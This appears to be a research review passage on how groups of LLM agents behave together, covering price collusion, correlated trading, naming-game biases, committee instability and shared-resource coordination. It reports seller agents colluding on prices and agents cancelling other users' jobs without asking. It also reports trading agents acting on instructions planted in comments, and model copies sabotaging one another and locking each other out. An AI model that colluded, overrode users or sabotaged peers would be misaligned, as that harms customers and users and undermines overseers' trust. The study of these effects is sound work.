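Anthropic tested three to eight sellers with identical wholesale costs, each trying to maximise its own profit. They began to collude almost immediately when given a private channel, and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Sellers with no direct channel still matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public list of offers.

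The private-channel result is stronger evidence of collusion than the matching prices, because sellers with the same costs would also match prices if they competed fiercely, though those prices would be close to cost. *Large Language Models Empowered Agent-based Modeling and Simulation* (2023) describes an earlier experiment with two firms, in which prices were near the competitive level when the firms couldn't communicate and closer to the monopoly level when they could. If Anthropic's sellers did keep prices high by watching a public list, blocking private messages would not be enough to prevent collusion.

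Agents sometimes cooperate instead of ruining a shared resource. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), they tended to cooperate both when dividing network capacity and when acting as firms that choose how much to produce, and their reasoning relied heavily on fairness. Cooperation helps everyone who uses the network, but when firms cooperate, they produce less and customers pay higher prices.

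In a financial market, the effect of acting alike depends on whether the agents' shared information is right. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) simulated trading in an asset whose true value rose from 100 to 120 and then fell to 90. As they replaced random traders with copies of a language model, the price followed the true value more closely. They then showed every agent the same eight comments, which claimed that the stated value was 25% to 30% too high. With these comments, the average gap between price and true value was five to seven times as large when all the traders were language models as when all were random.

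The comments also told the agents to trade on the lower figure, so the experiment partly tests whether agents obey instructions in what they read. Harm can also occur without bad information. In the sealed auctions described earlier, buyers and sellers with exact figures missed profitable trades because buyers bid too low and sellers asked too much.

### How group size settles a shared choice

The number of agents can determine what a same-model group agrees on. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) uses a naming game in which randomly paired agents each choose one of two words. They gain points if their words match, lose points if they don't, and remember their last five meetings. The whole group nearly always comes to agree, even though nobody asks it to.

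To simulate thousands of agents with less computation, the researchers measured how likely a model was to choose each word after every possible history. With five remembered meetings there are only 1,365 histories, so a simulation can look up the probabilities instead of running the model each time. They did this for GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B with 11 pairs of words.

Interaction could strengthen or reverse a preference that single agents already had, or create one where they had none. A lone Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". The result also depended on the model. Given "her" and "his", single agents started with nearly identical preferences, but groups of Phi or QwQ agents settled on "her" and groups of GPT-4o or Llama agents settled on "his".

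In a small group, a few early matches can lead the agents to settle on either word. In a large group, chance events mostly cancel out, and the model's slight bias toward one word decides the outcome. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. A developer who tests ten agents could therefore see a fairly balanced result and miss a strong bias that appears with a thousand.

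### Agreement within a run and between runs

A group whose members all agree may still reach a different decision when the experiment is run again. Flint and colleagues' results for GPT-4o with the words "African" and "White" show this. All the groups below ended in agreement. If $p$ is the probability that a group settles on "African", two separate runs end with the same word with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$.

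| Number of agents | Group settles on "African" | Two runs end with the same word |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% | 52% |
| 10 | 72.0% | 60% |
| 100 | 98.1% | 96% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% |

With three agents, all of them would agree in a single run, but a second run would match the first only about half the time.

In *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*, Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026) had committees of five agents discuss 12 policy scenarios for 20 rounds, choosing among three options in each. They set the temperature to 0, which should make a model always choose its most likely next word, but committees that used commercial models over the internet still diverged between identical runs.

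Part of that could come from small variations in the providers' computers. To rule this out, Shimao and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-7B on a single machine, where exact repeats produced identical transcripts. They then wrote 20 versions of each scenario that differed only in phrasing or formatting. These changes often led to a different final recommendation. When the agents judged the scenarios once, without discussion, the wording usually mattered less. Discussion therefore seems to magnify existing differences.

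They measured the distance between runs by comparing the committees' average preferences in each round, and fitted a growth rate $\lambda$ to it. The distance between rounds 3 and 20 then grows by a factor of $e^{17\lambda}$. For one health scenario, the fitted rates give these factors:

| Growth in the distance between identical runs | No assigned roles | Assigned roles |
|---|---|---|
| Five copies of GPT-4.1 mini | 1.5 | 2.5 |
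| Five different models | 5.0 | 2.4 |

Using different models made this committee less repeatable when the agents had no roles, but not when they had roles. A large factor doesn't necessarily mean a large final difference, because the starting distance may be tiny. The scenarios have no right answers, so instability here isn't the same as error, but it does make a single transcript poor evidence of what a committee would normally recommend.

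Showing agents only the last 3 arguments instead of the last 15 slowed the divergence in all four scenarios where the researchers tried it. But a shorter history could also cause more facts to be lost. In the news discussions described earlier, facts disappeared once agents could no longer see them.

### One agent for everyone or one for each user

The agents in most of these experiments had identical instructions, but in practice each may work for a different person. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) compared a single agent that served every user with a team in which each user had their own agent. They tested up to five recent models on 77 scenarios in four settings: a shared computing budget, a queue for merging code before a release, a clinic's calendar, and group orders or bookings. The single agent did better in every setting.

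| Percent of the best possible result (Opus 5 / Sonnet 5) | One agent for everyone | Separate agents that can talk | Separate agents with the best fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64 / 32 | 30 / 12 | Better than one agent with 4 or 8 users, but not 16 |
| Code queue | 92 / 93 | 81 / 78 | 97 / 97 |
| Clinic | 84.3 / 74.2 | 70.5 / 65.3 | 95.3 / 91.8 |

*For the clinic, the figure is the share of cases in which the urgent patient got an appointment in time and the displaced patient got a new one.*

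In the computing task, users wanted more than the budget allowed, but no agent decided which jobs mattered most, and many agents did nothing at all. As teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. The best fix was to add a leader with no jobs of its own and tell it to rank everyone's jobs by value. Agents on the GPT and Qwen models cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without asking between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Runs where this happened usually scored higher, so a good group score can hide bad treatment of individual users.

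Agents that share a budget can overspend it even if each agent's spending is checked separately. *Global Coherence* (2026) gives the example of two agents with a joint budget of 10. Each sees that spending 6 is within the budget, and together they spend 12. Checking the total in a common ledger would prevent this, as would fixed quotas, though quotas waste whatever an agent doesn't use. Neither method would determine which agent's job should come first.

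In the code queue, agents did better once they knew the release manager's order of priority and dropped the change that wouldn't fit. With the priorities stated, Opus 5 agents did about as well without a leader as with one.

In the clinic, agents had to move a routine appointment to make room for an urgent patient. They often avoided this by offering a waiting list or a later day, even when they had enough information to tell the case was urgent. The team outscored the single agent after its agents were told to insist on a same-day appointment, act on information from relatives and finish the booking before the call ended. But the single agent did not have those instructions and might have improved with them too. Opus 5 teams also did better when their agents could not message one another (81.0% against 69.5%), probably in part because the agents could still share information through patients'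 notes.

Group orders failed for a simpler reason. The agent placing the order would check out before reading about one user's special request, such as ordering only a side dish. That agent had been sent the request in at least 94% of completed orders but had read it in only 47% to 67%. Letting only a leader check out made little difference. Blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages fixed 73.1% of failed Opus 5 runs and 62.3% of failed Sonnet 5 runs, compared with 45.5% and 30.3% when the runs were simply repeated.

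Some of these failures come from something other than shared reasoning, because the single agent saw every request in one place while the separate agents had to pass information along. Results for one model at a time also can't show whether a team of different models would do better.

### A town that barely reacts to demand

Agents can also all fail to do the same things. In *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026) put 100 agents in a simulation of a tourist district in Pokhara, Nepal. The agents worked, shopped and ran businesses, and owners could change prices and wages. Most runs used the model Qwen3.8-27B and lasted two simulated weeks.

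When 12 times as many tourists arrived, businesses took in 4.62 times as much money. About 1.5 times as many businesses made sales, and each took in about 3.07 times as much. Total wages rose by only 3%, which could be due to chance, and owners changed about 0.3% of the 3,981 menu prices whether there were few tourists or many. In an ordinary town, owners would probably respond to such a rise in tourists by charging more and competing for staff.

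Agents also kept nearly all the money given directly to them. Twenty agents received 5,000 rupees each, and nearly two weeks later they still held 96.7% of it. Studies usually find that people spend between 20% and 50% of a windfall.

The design explains some of this. Prices started out fixed, and agents used the command to change them in only about 18 of 28,000 actions per run. Regmi and colleagues did not test whether reminding owners of that option would help. Each town ran on one model, so the experiment also doesn't show that a mixture of models would respond better. Results from a town on one model are a poor guide to a town on another, since replacing Qwen with gpt-oss-20b changed every outcome the researchers compared and lowered median wealth by 22.9%. Removing the agents' memory, by contrast, had no detectable effect on the economy.

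### Different models, histories and users

Mixing models reduces similar behaviour but doesn't eliminate it. In the naming task, Ballestero and colleagues found that two different models gave the same answer less often than two copies of the same model, but more often than two people. Giving the models descriptions of different people to imitate also reduced the similarity.

Ross and colleagues found something similar in trading decisions. They gave seven models 64 market scenarios and removed the part of each decision explained by the gap between price and true value. The remainders were correlated between models, so adding agents helped only up to a limit, as with the effective number of voters. The variance was 0.021 for one model, and averaging any number of agents drawn from the seven models could not bring it below about 0.010. More capable models were more alike, while coming from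 the same company made no clear difference. This fits the earlier finding that accurate models from different companies share wrong answers. However, the link to capability was tested on 21 pairs drawn from only seven models, so it is less certain than it would be with 21 independent pairs.

Different histories probably help as well. Anthropic expects agents outside the laboratory to vary more than its own did, because they will have different backgrounds and often different models. It still expects them to be more alike than people in the same situation. Agents built on the same model can also become less alike as they work. In a search for software flaws, 45 agents with identical instructions and a shared forum built their own tools and specialised in different kinds of flaw. They found many flaws that agents working separately had missed, partly because they were free to look in more places.

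Agents working for different users act somewhat less alike, since a buyer's agent and a seller's agent have different aims. Instructions from different owners also kept results varied in Imas, Lee and Misra's bargaining study. But different aims can lead to conflict. Anthropic told three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. The copies assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another's work. With Mythos 5, 98% of 120 runs still ended in a truce. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs either ended with one agent locking the others out or never settled.
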